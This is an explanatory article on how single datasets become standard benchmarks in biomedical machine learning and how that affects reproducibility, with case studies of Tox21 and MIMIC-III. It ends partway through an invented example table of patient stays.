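# Benchmark datasets in biomedical machine learning: how one dataset becomes the standard, and what that does to reproducibility

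## What a benchmark is and how one dataset becomes the standard

In machine learning, researchers compare methods using a benchmark, which consists of a dataset, a task, a rule for dividing the data and a metric. Biomedical benchmarks include chest X-rays with a list of diseases for each image, intensive-care records, brain scans, and laboratory measurements of how toxic chemicals are. A research group usually assembles the dataset once, for its own purposes. Other groups then test their methods on it, sometimes for many years, and the field comes to use those scores to judge which method is best.

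Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, trace benchmarking to government funders who, after the field lost money and confidence in the "AI winter" of the 1980s, wanted to know what their grants had bought. Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, point out that reviewers, editors and funding agencies in computational biology now rely on benchmarks too, partly because people choosing between methods are often not expert in both the biology and the computing.

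### A small invented example

Suppose a hospital has the records of 1,000 surgical patients, 200 of whom developed a kidney injury after the operation. A research group wants a model that uses blood tests taken before surgery to identify patients at risk. The group divides the patients at random into 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. It fits the model's internal numbers to the training patients' data. Most methods also have settings that a person must choose, such as how complex the model may become, so the group tries several and keeps the version that does best on the validation patients. It then scores that version once on the test patients. The score is a fair estimate of performance on new patients from the same hospital because the test patients were not used to fit or choose the model.

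The split is the rule for dividing the data, and it need not be random. If some patients had two operations, the group should split by patient, so that nobody appears in both training and test data. If the hospital wants to predict next year's injuries, a split by date better matches that use. Chemists often prefer a scaffold split, which keeps molecules with the same core structure in the same part. The same method can get quite different scores under different splits.

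The metric matters as much. About 30 of the 150 test patients will have had a kidney injury, so a program that always answers "no injury" is right about 80% of the time but never detects an injury. A common alternative to accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Pairing each of the 30 injured patients with each of the 120 uninjured ones gives 3,600 pairs. If the model gives the injured patient the higher risk in 2,880 of them, its AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

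A score of 0.80 means little without a comparison, so the group also runs a baseline, a simpler or older method, on the same patients. Suppose logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, reaches 0.78. If the group publishes the data and the split, others can add their own results, and a public ranking of those results is called a leaderboard. The new method would rank above logistic regression, but the evidence for that order is weak because the test set has only 30 injured patients, which makes the standard error of each AUC around 0.05.

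### Leakage and adaptive overfitting

One reason a test score can be too high is leakage, in which the model is trained with information about the test cases that it would not have in real use. In the hospital example, the group might carelessly include as an input whether the patient received dialysis in the week after surgery. The AUC would be very high, but the program would be useless before an operation, when that information does not yet exist.

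Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types of leakage. Four come from a failure to keep training and test data apart: having no test set, preparing both sets together (for instance when filling in missing values), using the test cases to help choose the input variables, and leaving duplicates across the two sets. The fifth is the use of an input that should not be available to the model, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. The other three concern test data that do not match the scientific claim. The test cases may predate the training cases, or they may come from the same patients, as happened in a study of tissue images. They may also be an unrepresentative sample, as in an autism study that left out the borderline cases, which are often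 the hardest to diagnose. Such sampling bias need not involve any information passing from the test set to the model, and earlier writers did not count it as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like the other types, it creates a spurious link between inputs and outcome and inflates the score.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that documented leakage errors across 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. Because they searched for reports of failure, these totals are a lower bound on the number of affected papers and don't show how common the errors are. Their re-analysis of 12 papers on predicting civil war is more telling. They found errors only in the four papers that claimed complex models beat logistic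 regression. After correction, that advantage disappeared in three of them and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a crisis because they see the same errors in many fields and no general remedy in place.

The second reason is adaptive overfitting, which means repeatedly choosing among methods by their scores on one test set until the choice fits that set. It can happen even when the data has no faults. If 100 groups each test a model on the hospital's 150 test patients, and every model's true accuracy is 85%, luck alone will typically move a score by about three percentage points in either direction. If the models make their mistakes independently, the best will score around 92%, and the group that built it can publish the result. A single group can get the same effect by trying 100 settings and reporting the best test score, which is called test-set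 tuning. Real models tend to fail on the same cases, so the true gain from luck is smaller. Researchers have measured how much smaller by running old models on new test sets.

Schwartz and colleagues compare repeated testing to the early searches for disease genes, where each additional test raised the chance of a false discovery. They classify it as a form of "leaderboard effect", separate from leakage. Leakage can spoil even the first reported score, and fixing it means repairing the inputs or the split. Adaptive overfitting builds up as people reuse the test set, so the remedy is a fresh test set or a limit on how often people may consult the old one. A fresh sample from the same hospital would expose the lucky model above, but the dialysis variable would still inflate the score.

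### Three meanings of "reproducible"

A second group downloads the code and records behind the published AUC of 0.80, runs them and gets the same number. This is computational reproducibility, which means obtaining the published result again from the same data and code. A third group reports 0.83 for a rival method, using its own random split of the 1,000 patients. Its result may be sound, but the two scores are not comparable because the groups did not measure them on the same data in the same way. A fourth group collects records from new patients and checks whether the new method still beats logistic regression. This is replication, which tests whether a finding holds on newly collected data. In external validation, a related test, researchers leave the trained model unchanged and test it on data from a different source, such as another hospital.

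Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the BUPA Liver Disorders dataset, which holds blood-test results and a record of how much each person drank. Its creators added a last column to mark which rows were for training and which were for testing. The documentation did not explain this clearly, and many highly cited papers mistook that column for the diagnosis and trained models to predict it. Rerunning such an analysis could reproduce the published figure exactly, and two such papers could be comparable with each other, but we would learn nothing about liver disease from either.

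Because of cases like this, Kapoor and Narayanan want a stricter definition of "reproducible", one that requires the code and data to be available and the data analysis to be correct. Under the narrow computational definition, a result that depends on a bug would still count as reproducible.

### From one group's data to everyone's test

A standard dataset begins as data that one team collected to answer its own question. Medical data are expensive to gather because they need expert labels, ethical approval and privacy protections, so the team collects what its question requires and the law allows. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) stresses that decisions about a dataset start before the first image is collected. Even the word "opacity", which radiologists use for a pale area on a chest X-ray, can mean different things in different countries. Anyone who later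 uses the labels for another question inherits those decisions, usually without knowing what they were.

The team then releases the data, ideally with a fixed split. The team gains citations, and other researchers can use the dataset to compare results. The fixed split is often undervalued. Seven of the 22 papers in Kapoor and Narayanan's survey reported problems even with standard, widely used datasets, often because nobody had settled the split and the metric. Not every released dataset catches on. Sourget, Akkoç and colleagues (2024), in *[Citation needed] Data usage and citation practices in medical imaging conferences*, tracked 20 public datasets through conference papers from 2013 to 2023. Use of CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection, grew strongly, while PadChest, released at about the same time, was almost absent. Sourget and colleagues suggest that updates or an organised competition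 might explain such differences, but they did not test this.

Convenience is the next reason a dataset becomes standard. Once a software library or online repository carries it, a newcomer can load it with a line or two of code, as chemists can with the collections MoleculeNet and TDC. This saves days of work and prevents many small preparation errors, but it also leads to more copies, which may differ. For years, several versions of Iris, a classic table of flower measurements, circulated with different values for some flowers, so published scores on "Iris" are not necessarily comparable. This is an example of benchmark drift, in which a benchmark's data, split or metric changes while its name stays the same. Copies can also lose their provenance, the record of who collected the data, when, where, how and from whom. Sourget and colleagues found papers that cited a "backup" on the data-sharing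 site Kaggle as if it were the original, often with the licence and descriptive information removed. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues likewise judged that such community platforms manage their collections in ways that fall short of recommended practice for documenting medical images.

Then somebody publishes the first comparison, a table of five or ten methods and their scores on the dataset. After that, the easiest way to present a new method is to add a row. The author can copy the old scores and use the available computing time on the new method. This is reasonable if all the methods were tested under the same conditions, but readers often cannot tell whether they were.

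Reviewers also help make a dataset the standard, because a table of scores on a familiar benchmark is the quickest way to see whether a new method beats the others. Longjohn and colleagues describe the top score as a key factor in peer review. But these tables often cannot support the rankings reviewers take from them. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods and printed the winning figure in bold, but no more than 13% backed the claim with a significance test. The median lead was 0.01 on the usual metrics. The median test set had 500 images for classification tasks and 62 for tasks that involved outlining a structure. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that in 86% of the classification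 papers and 53% of the outlining papers, there was more than a 5% chance that the winner was no better than the runner-up. They did not have the raw results, so they used other datasets to estimate how far competing models agree, and their conclusion held when they varied that estimate.

Newcomers have good reasons to choose the dataset everyone else uses. A doctoral student who does so can compare against a dozen earlier results without rerunning them, and reviewers already know the task. With a better but obscure dataset, the student would have to rerun every baseline and defend the choice. According to Longjohn and colleagues, selecting datasets already in the literature has become the default. Each new paper that uses the same dataset adds a result to compare against, which makes the choice easier for the next author.

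### What a shared standard buys

Fields keep using one dataset partly out of inertia, but also because doing so has benefits, which Koch and colleagues describe fairly. Well-funded institutions pay to collect and label the data, so people without such funding can take part. A single agreed measure turns a complicated argument about methods into a comparison that anyone can read. Researchers can also see whether work on a task is advancing without waiting for slower judgements such as peer review.

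Research on satellite images shows what happens when a field has no standard benchmark. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers on large models trained on satellite images for reuse in many tasks. The papers used 401 different benchmarks, and 35% of those with usable data tested on none of the ten most popular. At least two papers reported scores for each of 252 combinations of model, benchmark and procedure. Most scores agreed closely, with a median gap of 0.1 points, but 47 combinations differed by 5 points or more. One model scored 30.1 on a plantation-mapping task in one paper and 62.2 in another, and neither paper gives enough detail to show whether the set-ups matched. Corley and colleagues conclude that nobody can rank these models from the published record. They recommend a shared core of benchmarks.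 Because a shared dataset does not by itself make scores comparable, their recommendations also include a common testing tool and a label on every copied number.

### How far concentration has gone

The best-known measurement of dataset use across machine learning is that of Koch and colleagues, and it is now a piece of history: it covers papers from 2015 to 2020. They downloaded the catalogue of Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and automated searches linked papers to the datasets they used. Their main analysis took in 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks, such as image generation or sentiment analysis. For each task they computed a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for unequal incomes. If a task has *n* datasets and papers use dataset *i* a total of *x<sub>i</sub>* times, with mean *x̄*, then

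$$G = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The coefficient is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Four datasets with 70, 10, 10 and 10 uses give 0.60, the median that Koch and colleagues found for tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. The rise was weaker in language processing, where the size and direction of the change depended on the statistical model.

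Researchers also relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks, which accounted for at least 57.8% of dataset use in more than half of the tasks. The corresponding figure was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. For most tasks, researchers had created more datasets than they had imported, but they used the new ones less. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses.

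Koch and colleagues do not treat borrowing or concentration as a fault in itself, and they acknowledge that their volunteer-built catalogue has gaps and debatable task labels. The Gini coefficient is also limited, because it measures how unequally datasets are used, not whether any two papers share one. Corley and colleagues obtained 0.51 for satellite imagery, not far below 0.60, even though a third of papers in that field use none of the ten leading benchmarks.

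Medical imaging researchers were slow to adopt shared data. In *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers*, Heller, Rickman and colleagues (2019) randomly sampled 100 machine-learning papers from each MICCAI meeting between 2014 and 2018. Of the 500 papers, 271 (54.2%) used only private data, though the share fell from 64% in 2014 to 44% in 2018. Papers that used public data received 60.8% more citations per year (95% confidence interval 28.1% to 110.2%), controlling for whether their code had been released and whether the paper was free to read.

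The gap does not show that public data cause citations. Heller and colleagues could not control for the authors' reputation, and they make no causal claim. Well-known groups may adopt public benchmarks sooner, and public datasets may cluster around topics that many people already work on. A paper may also be cited because later authors need its results for their comparison tables. In that case the dataset would contribute to the citations, but they would reflect its role as a shared basis for comparison more than the quality of the work.

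Later counts cover narrower fields. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review from May 2026, found that among 371 studies of AI in cancer imaging from 2017 to 2024, 40.2% used open data, 26.9% used a mixture and 22.9% used data that were not open. The sample differs too much from Heller and colleagues' to show a trend, but clearly only a minority of studies used private data alone. Within single specialties, studies still depend on a few datasets. For cervical smears, *Application of artificial intelligence in cervical cytology*, from January 2026, counted 74 records of dataset use, of which 16 were for the Herlev dataset, 15 for SIPaKMeD and another 10 for both together.

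*Systematic Review: AI Applications in Liver Imaging* (2025) found that 41.64% of studies that detect or outline structures used the LiTS dataset, and that only about 10% of studies explicitly mentioned a test on external data. The second most popular liver dataset, 3DIRCADb, is part of LiTS, so anyone who trains on LiTS and tests on 3DIRCADb is testing on training cases. Such overlap is common. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (August 2026) counted 47,049 scans in the public collections it examined, of which 23,746 were original and the rest repeats. An author who uses several datasets in good faith may therefore have far less independent evidence than the number of datasets suggests.

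A dataset can also lose its standard status. In general machine learning, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that use of ImageNet, for many years the leading collection of labelled photographs, peaked in 2022. The share of papers devoted to datasets and benchmarks rose from 10.07% that year to 18.16% in the part of 2025 covered by the survey. Koch and colleagues' figures on neglected new datasets show that more benchmarks do not necessarily mean less concentration.

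People keep discovering things about a dataset while it is in use, such as wrong labels or a marking on the image that gives away the diagnosis. These discoveries appear in separate papers, which users of the dataset easily miss. Some of CheXpert's creators later helped to write a proper description of it, but the dataset's own page does not link to that description. An ordinary review article would also go out of date, so Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues have proposed a living review of medical-imaging datasets, which contributors would keep updating. It combines an overview article, separate documents for individual datasets and a searchable database that connects each dataset with later findings. The first version linked 16 datasets of skin and chest images to 24 findings. The review depends on volunteers to extend it and does not yet have anyone to check what they add.

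## Tox21: a toxicity dataset that changed while keeping its name

Tox21 is a collection of laboratory results on the toxicity of several thousand chemicals. Researchers have used it since 2014 to compare programs that predict toxicity from a chemical's structure. It is a clear case of benchmark drift, because two papers that report a score on "Tox21" may have used different test molecules, data splits and rules for missing results.

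### The 2014 challenge

Tox21 is named after "Toxicology in the 21st Century", a US government programme that tests drugs and environmental chemicals on cells, as a faster and cheaper alternative to animal tests. In 2014 the programme invited outside teams to predict the results of twelve of its laboratory tests, or assays, from chemical structure alone. Seven assays cover hormone-like signalling, such as whether a chemical activates the oestrogen receptor, and five cover the cell's responses to stress, such as DNA damage. An "active" result means that the chemical disturbed one of these processes, which is far from proof that it harms people.

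The organisers released 11,764 training records with their results. They also released the structures of 296 "leaderboard" compounds, on which teams could test their models during the first phase, and later published their results. Together these make the 12,060 training compounds that most descriptions mention. For the final ranking, teams predicted results for 647 further compounds, which the organisers kept secret until the contest ended. The score was the average AUC across the twelve assays.

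About 30% of the entries in the training table are blank. *Structure–activity relationship-based chemical classification of highly imbalanced Tox21 datasets* lists four possible outcomes for a compound in an assay: active, inactive, inconclusive and not tested. Only the first two count as labels, so a blank can mean that the compound was not tested or that the result was inconclusive. The original files also contained duplicate compounds and inconsistent labels, according to *Identifying Protein Features and Pathways Responsible for Toxicity Using Machine Learning*.

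DeepTox, from Johannes Kepler University (JKU) Linz in Austria, won the challenge. *DeepTox* (Mayr, Klambauer and colleagues, 2016) describes the system as a combination of models dominated by deep neural networks, which pass their input through several layers of simple computing units. Most of these networks were trained on all twelve assays together, so that patterns found in some assays could improve predictions for others with few active compounds. DeepTox reached an average AUC of 0.846 and came first in nine of the challenge's fifteen rankings, including the overall one.

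*Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues, 2025) compares this result to the "ImageNet moment" of 2012, when deep learning transformed computer vision. The result greatly improved deep learning's reputation among drug companies, but the margin over the runner-up, which scored 0.838, was modest. When Mayr and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately, the deep network scored 0.837, a support vector machine (an older technique that compares molecules by similarity) 0.832, and a random forest (which averages many decision trees) 0.820. The team also added measurements from public databases to DeepTox's training data, which gave it an advantage unrelated to its networks.

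### Why three collections adopted it

After the contest, most researchers encountered Tox21 as part of a larger collection, MoleculeNet. In *MoleculeNet* (2017), Wu, Ramsundar and colleagues complained that researchers tested new methods on different datasets, so nobody could tell whether a method was an improvement. Large public databases of chemical measurements had no fixed splits or metrics. MoleculeNet combined 17 datasets covering more than 700,000 compounds and recommended a split and metric for each. It is part of DeepChem, a free software library that also splits the data and tests models. The 2024 survey *Impact of Domain Knowledge and Multi-Modality on Intelligent Molecular Property Prediction* uses MoleculeNet as its main benchmark because of its broad coverage and wide use.

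The Open Graph Benchmark serves a different community, people who study machine learning on graphs, which are networks of points and links. A molecule can be treated as a graph, with its atoms as the points and its bonds as the links. Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020), in *Open Graph Benchmark*, found that researchers were already using MoleculeNet but splitting its data in different ways, which made fair comparison hard. They therefore adopted its molecular datasets and fixed one split for each.

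Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) has a wider scope. Huang, Fu and colleagues argued in *Therapeutics Data Commons* (2021) that machine-learning researchers neglected drug development partly because its data were scattered across many repositories and took expert knowledge to prepare. TDC offered 66 prepared datasets and 29 leaderboards through one Python library.

All three projects aimed to make scores comparable, and they largely succeed for people who use the same collection with the same settings. Problems arise when people compare scores across versions. According to Ebner and colleagues, the Open Graph Benchmark and TDC both took their Tox21 data from MoleculeNet, so they inherited its changes. JKU Linz offered a copy closer to the original, the *Tox21 Machine Learning Data Set*, which has the 12,060 training and 647 test compounds and marks missing results as missing. But it is a single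 dataset on a university website, and a researcher who wanted to test a method on ten datasets had good reason to prefer a library.

### What changed

Ebner and colleagues compared the challenge data with the versions that DeepChem distributes. The table shows two of DeepChem's three splits. It omits the stratified split, which resembles the random one.

| | Original challenge | MoleculeNet, random split | MoleculeNet, scaffold split |
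|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 11,764 | 6,258 | 6,258 |
| Validation records | 296 | 782 | 782 |
| Test records | 647 | 783 | 783 |
| Missing results in the test part | 10.2% | 16.0% | 23.9% |
| Active share of known test results | 7.0% | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| Active share in the mitochondrial assay | 11.0% | 15.9% | 18.5% |

The fall in training data is less severe than it looks. Ebner and colleagues describe a reduction from 12,060 molecules to 8,043 "or even 6,258". Their appendix shows that the original 11,764 training records contain only 8,043 different compounds, so removing duplicates is enough to reach that figure. MoleculeNet then puts 80% of its molecules in the training set, and 6,258 is 80% of 7,823. MoleculeNet's total is itself uncertain, since Wu and colleagues give 7,831 compounds in a table and 8,014 in the text.

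The new test set matters far more. None of the MoleculeNet splits keeps the original 647 test compounds, many of which had no close chemical relative in the training data. A random split tends to put close relatives on both sides, which makes the task easier. Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) show how much this can matter in *ToxLens*. They trained a model on eleven toxicity tasks, eight of them from Tox21, and sorted the test molecules by their similarity to the training data. The average AUC was 0.77 for the least similar quarter and 0.86 for the most similar.

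The collections also differ in how they split the data. Wu and colleagues warned that random splits are often wrong for chemical data, but still recommended one for Tox21. *Identifying Semantic Component for Robust Molecular Property Prediction* (2023) lists the Open Graph Benchmark's version with the same 7,831 molecules and a scaffold split. A score therefore means little unless the paper states which version it used. In MoleculeNet's first comparison, for instance, the best method on Tox21 was a graph network, which learns from the pattern of atoms and bonds. It had an AUC of 0.829. On the original test set, a random forest scores 0.829, and the graph networks trained from scratch score lower.

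The different shares of active compounds affect precision, the fraction of flagged compounds that really are active. A higher share does not automatically raise AUC, because AUC compares pairs of one active and one inactive compound. The figures also confirm that the new test sets contain a different mix of chemicals.

### When a blank becomes "inactive"

MoleculeNet fills each blank with a zero, the code for "inactive", and supplies a mask, a second table that marks which zeros to ignore. This is harmless as long as the software uses the mask. DeepTox relied on one too. In training, it adjusted its network to make the following error as small as possible for each compound:

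$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{12} m_k\,\bigl[t_k\log y_k+(1-t_k)\log(1-y_k)\bigr]$$

Here *t<sub>k</sub>* is the laboratory result for assay *k* (1 for active, 0 for inactive), and *y<sub>k</sub>* is the predicted probability of activity. The mask, *m<sub>k</sub>*, is 0 where there is no result, so that assay adds nothing to the error.

Ebner and colleagues cautiously report that TDC's version keeps the zeros but appears to have lost the mask, so that every unknown result counts as inactive. They do not estimate how much this has changed published scores. To see the possible effect, suppose a model ranks ten compounds in one assay, and four of them have no laboratory result.

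| Compound | Laboratory result | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | active | 0.90 |
| B | none | 0.80 |
| C | inactive | 0.70 |
| D | none | 0.65 |
| E | active | 0.60 |
| F | none | 0.50 |
| G | inactive | 0.40 |
| H | inactive | 0.30 |
| I | none | 0.20 |
| J | inactive | 0.10 |

With the mask, only the six measured compounds count. Two actives and four inactives make eight pairs. A ranks above all four inactives and E above three, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Without the mask, there are eight "inactives" and sixteen pairs. A ranks above all eight and E above five, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. The model's predictions haven't changed, but its score is lower, partly because it ranked B above E, even though a laboratory test might show that B is active.

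The error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model gets only six of the eight measured pairs right, an AUC of 0.75, but puts all four unmeasured compounds at the bottom. Without the mask, it gets all eight extra pairs right and scores 14/16, or 0.875, so the worse model now ranks higher. A model could do this by learning which kinds of chemical the laboratories seldom tested.

Leaving out the mask also harms training. If the first model gives B a score of 0.80 during training, B adds nothing to the error when the mask is in place. Without the mask, B adds −log(0.20), or 1.61, and the network learns to give chemicals like B lower scores. This affects many entries, since only 74.4% of molecules in the training set of MoleculeNet's random split have a result for the antioxidant-response assay. Of those, 16.1% are active, but the active share drops to 12.0% if the blanks count as inactive.

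New versions still appear under the old name. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) uses a cleaned copy of Tox21 from another source, TOXRIC.

### The original test set restored

Ebner and colleagues went back to the 647 original test compounds and built a public leaderboard around them. Entrants put their model online, and the leaderboard software sends it the 647 structures as text. The model returns a probability for every compound in all twelve assays. The software rejects incomplete answers, so nobody can gain by skipping difficult molecules. It then calculates the score itself, using the average AUC as in 2014. Before a score becomes official, the administrators check that the entrant has supplied working code to train the model from scratch.

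To start the leaderboard, Ebner and colleagues tuned and trained five methods, running each five times with different random starting points, and added two pre-trained models. They copied DeepTox's score from the 2016 paper. JKU Linz's *Tox21 Leaderboard* had 14 entries by July 2026, and the table gives the main ones. The last column, ΔAUC-PR, shows how much better a method is than random ordering at ranking active compounds near the top.

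| Method | What it is | AUC, November 2025 | AUC, July 2026 | ΔAUC-PR, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTox | combined models, challenge winner | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.302 |
| CLAMP+RF | pre-trained network with a random forest | – | 0.844 | 0.317 |
| Self-normalizing network | single deep network, 2017 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.261 |
| CheMeleon | pre-trained graph network from MIT | – | 0.838 | 0.294 |
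| Random forest | average of many decision trees | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.299 |
| XGBoost | decision trees built one after another | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.277 |
| Chemprop | graph network with chemical descriptors | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.232 |
| Graph isomorphism network | graph network | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.244 |
| TabPFN | pre-trained model for tables | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.262 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | general language model | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.083 |

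The other four entries score between 0.799 and 0.827. GPT-OSS worked "zero-shot", meaning it received a description of the assay and the molecule's structure but no training examples from Tox21. It dates from August 2025, and the leaderboard has no newer general language model, so its score is a poor guide to what such models can do now.

### Has toxicity prediction improved?

Ebner and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the field has made substantial progress in ten years, which is a weaker claim than saying it has made none. Published scores cannot settle the question because so many come from altered data, and no later method has exceeded DeepTox's average AUC on the original test.

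The test set is small and has especially few active compounds. Strømme and colleagues count 12 actives in the androgen-receptor assay and 8 in a related assay that measures direct binding to the same receptor. On the androgen-receptor assay, their model's AUC of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.97. Combining their twelve intervals as if the assays were independent gives a standard error of about 0.013 for the average AUC. DeepTox's lead over the random forest is 0.017. Two methods tested on the same molecules share some sampling error, so the gap could still be real, but showing that would take a compound-by-compound comparison. The margins that Ebner and colleagues report, such as ±0.002 for the self-normalizing network, reflect only random variation between training runs.

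Those two assays with few active molecules also count as much as any other in the average. If we drop them from the July 2026 figures, CLAMP+RF and DeepTox still lead at about 0.85, but the random forest rises to 0.840 and the self-normalizing network falls to 0.836. The network's place near the top therefore depends heavily on the twenty active molecules in those assays. It also scores lower than the random forest on ΔAUC-PR.

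DeepTox's score is hard to interpret. Its extra training data may account for part of its lead, in which case the leaderboard understates how much the methods have improved. The twelve assay scores in the 2016 paper average 0.853, not the stated 0.846, probably because the team entered several versions and the table mixes them. The self-normalizing network nearly matches DeepTox with a single model, which makes it simpler, though not more accurate.

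There is also a conflict of interest, because Günter Klambauer, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, helped create both DeepTox and the self-normalizing network, and the Linz group ran 11 of the 14 entries on its own leaderboard. Researchers usually know best how to tune their own methods. However, the code is public, and the group's random forest scored higher in 2025 than in 2016 (0.829 against 0.820), which does not suggest that they neglected competing methods. Outside evidence also lessens the concern. Strømme and colleagues in Australia trained their new graph-based model on the challenge data and reached 0.82 on the original test set, which they acknowledge is below DeepTox.

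DeepTox's team made its predictions without seeing the test results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has since published those results, along with every entrant's predictions. Later researchers could therefore have adjusted their methods to fit the results. Any such adjustment would raise the newer methods' scores, so it cannot explain why they have not outperformed DeepTox.

The best evidence for progress comes from the same university. *Benchmarking recent Deep Learning methods on the extended Tox21 data set* reports an average AUC of 0.91 for the best methods, which were graph networks trained on many assays together and modern Hopfield networks, which have a built-in memory. Random forests did worse "by a substantial margin". The 0.91 is not comparable with DeepTox's 0.846 because the data differ, but the ranking of methods is still informative, because Ebner and colleagues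 found the opposite order when they trained two graph networks and a random forest. Newer networks may need more data than the original challenge provides to show an advantage. The twelve assays may also leave little room for improvement. Ebner and colleagues note that DeepTox already predicted the mitochondrial assay almost as well as a laboratory experiment could.

New measurements would be a better test than reusing the same 647 compounds. The organisers of a later contest, Tox24, set it up to see how far methods had come since Tox21. *Analysis of Tox24 challenge results* (2025) explains that entrants had to predict how strongly chemicals bind to transthyretin, a protein in the blood, and that the final ranking used 300 compounds whose results they had not seen. This task differs from the original twelve, so the Tox24 scores cannot be compared directly with those from 2014. Measuring progress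 directly would require running DeepTox or another method from that time on the new compounds too.

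## MIMIC-III: intensive-care studies without a shared cohort

MIMIC-III is a database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Researchers often use it to compare programs that predict which patients will die. Unlike Tox21, which began with a fixed test set that later copies replaced, MIMIC-III began without one. Everyone could download the same tables, but each research group chose its own split and its own cohort (the patients or hospital stays included in a study).

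### Why researchers chose it

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 53,423 stays in intensive care units (ICUs) by 38,597 adults between 2001 and 2012, and records of 7,870 newborns. Hospital admissions have an average of 4,579 bedside observations and 380 laboratory results. The tables also include drugs, doctors' notes, billing codes and dates of death.

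When MIMIC-III appeared, it was the only free database of its kind. Applicants had to take a course on protecting research participants and sign an agreement, and approval took at least a week. After that, they could run any analysis they liked. Several universities also used MIMIC in their courses, so students learned to work with it early.

The database's creators kept its 26 tables close to the hospital's raw records and tried not to build in assumptions. That made the data useful for many questions, but every user had to decide who counts as an adult, how to handle patients who return, and how long a stay must last to be included.

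### Rebuilding 28 studies

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, examined the effects of this freedom. They found 328 studies that used MIMIC. After screening these and adding some from reference lists, they had 28 studies that predicted mortality, containing 38 experiments. For each experiment, they tried to select the same patients using only the published description, which must be possible before anyone can reproduce the score.

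In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest gap was 11,767 patients, between the 10,202 that Ghassemi and colleagues reported in 2015 and the 21,969 in the rebuilt cohort. Cohorts of similar size could still contain different patients. Grnarova and colleagues reported 31,244 patients in 2016, and the rebuilt cohort had 29,572, but the death rates one year after discharge were 12.1% and 24.6%. The original study probably excluded people who died in hospital but did not say so, perhaps because the rule seemed obvious. One of the closest matches was a study whose cohort also appears in a PhD thesis, which had room to describe it in detail. Only 3 of the 28 papers had public code.

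Johnson, Pollard and Mark then trained two standard models on each rebuilt cohort without tuning them. One was logistic regression, and the other was gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another. Logistic regression equalled or beat the best published AUC in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting did so in 82%. Those percentages match the results for the 22 experiments on death in hospital. Over all 38 experiments, the paper's results give 71% and 84%.

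These figures do not show that the published models were worse than logistic regression, because the two were tested on different patients. For example, *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) limits its mortality task to stays of at least 48 hours, which leaves 21,139. The rebuilt version has 45,493 stays, so it evidently lacks the 48-hour rule. Logistic regression scored 0.929 on it, against a published 0.863 for a neural network. But for a patient who died after 30 hours, the rebuilt data probably included readings from the last hours of life, which make death much easier to predict. When Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the same patients, the neural networks did better, though only three of the six were significantly better at predicting mortality.

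Four of the experiments allow a fairer comparison because they all used the same 4,000 patients from a 2012 contest. Logistic regression reached 0.827 and beat one of the four published scores. Gradient boosting reached 0.846 and beat three, one of them by only 0.0004. The standard models still look competitive on this shared cohort, but the large gaps disappear.

Johnson, Pollard and Mark acknowledge that the mismatch in patients confounds their comparison. They chose not to contact the original authors because they wanted to know what a reader could reproduce from the paper alone. Many of the 28 papers used mortality prediction only as a quick check on a model built for another purpose, so their authors had little reason to improve the score.

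### Ten stays, two cohorts

Two published sets of rules select different cohorts from MIMIC-III. For their mortality task, Harutyunyan and colleagues take patients aged 18 or over, drop any hospital admission with more than one ICU stay, require at least 48 hours in the ICU, and predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) takes patients aged 15 or over and uses only each person's first ICU stay, which must last between 12 hours and 10 days. Its mortality tasks, one of which predicts death in the ICU, use the first 24 hours of data and require at least 30 hours.

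Here are ten invented stays, with far more deaths than a real unit would have.

| Patient | Age | Hours in the ICU | Outcome | 48-hour rules | 24-hour rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | died in the ICU | – | – |
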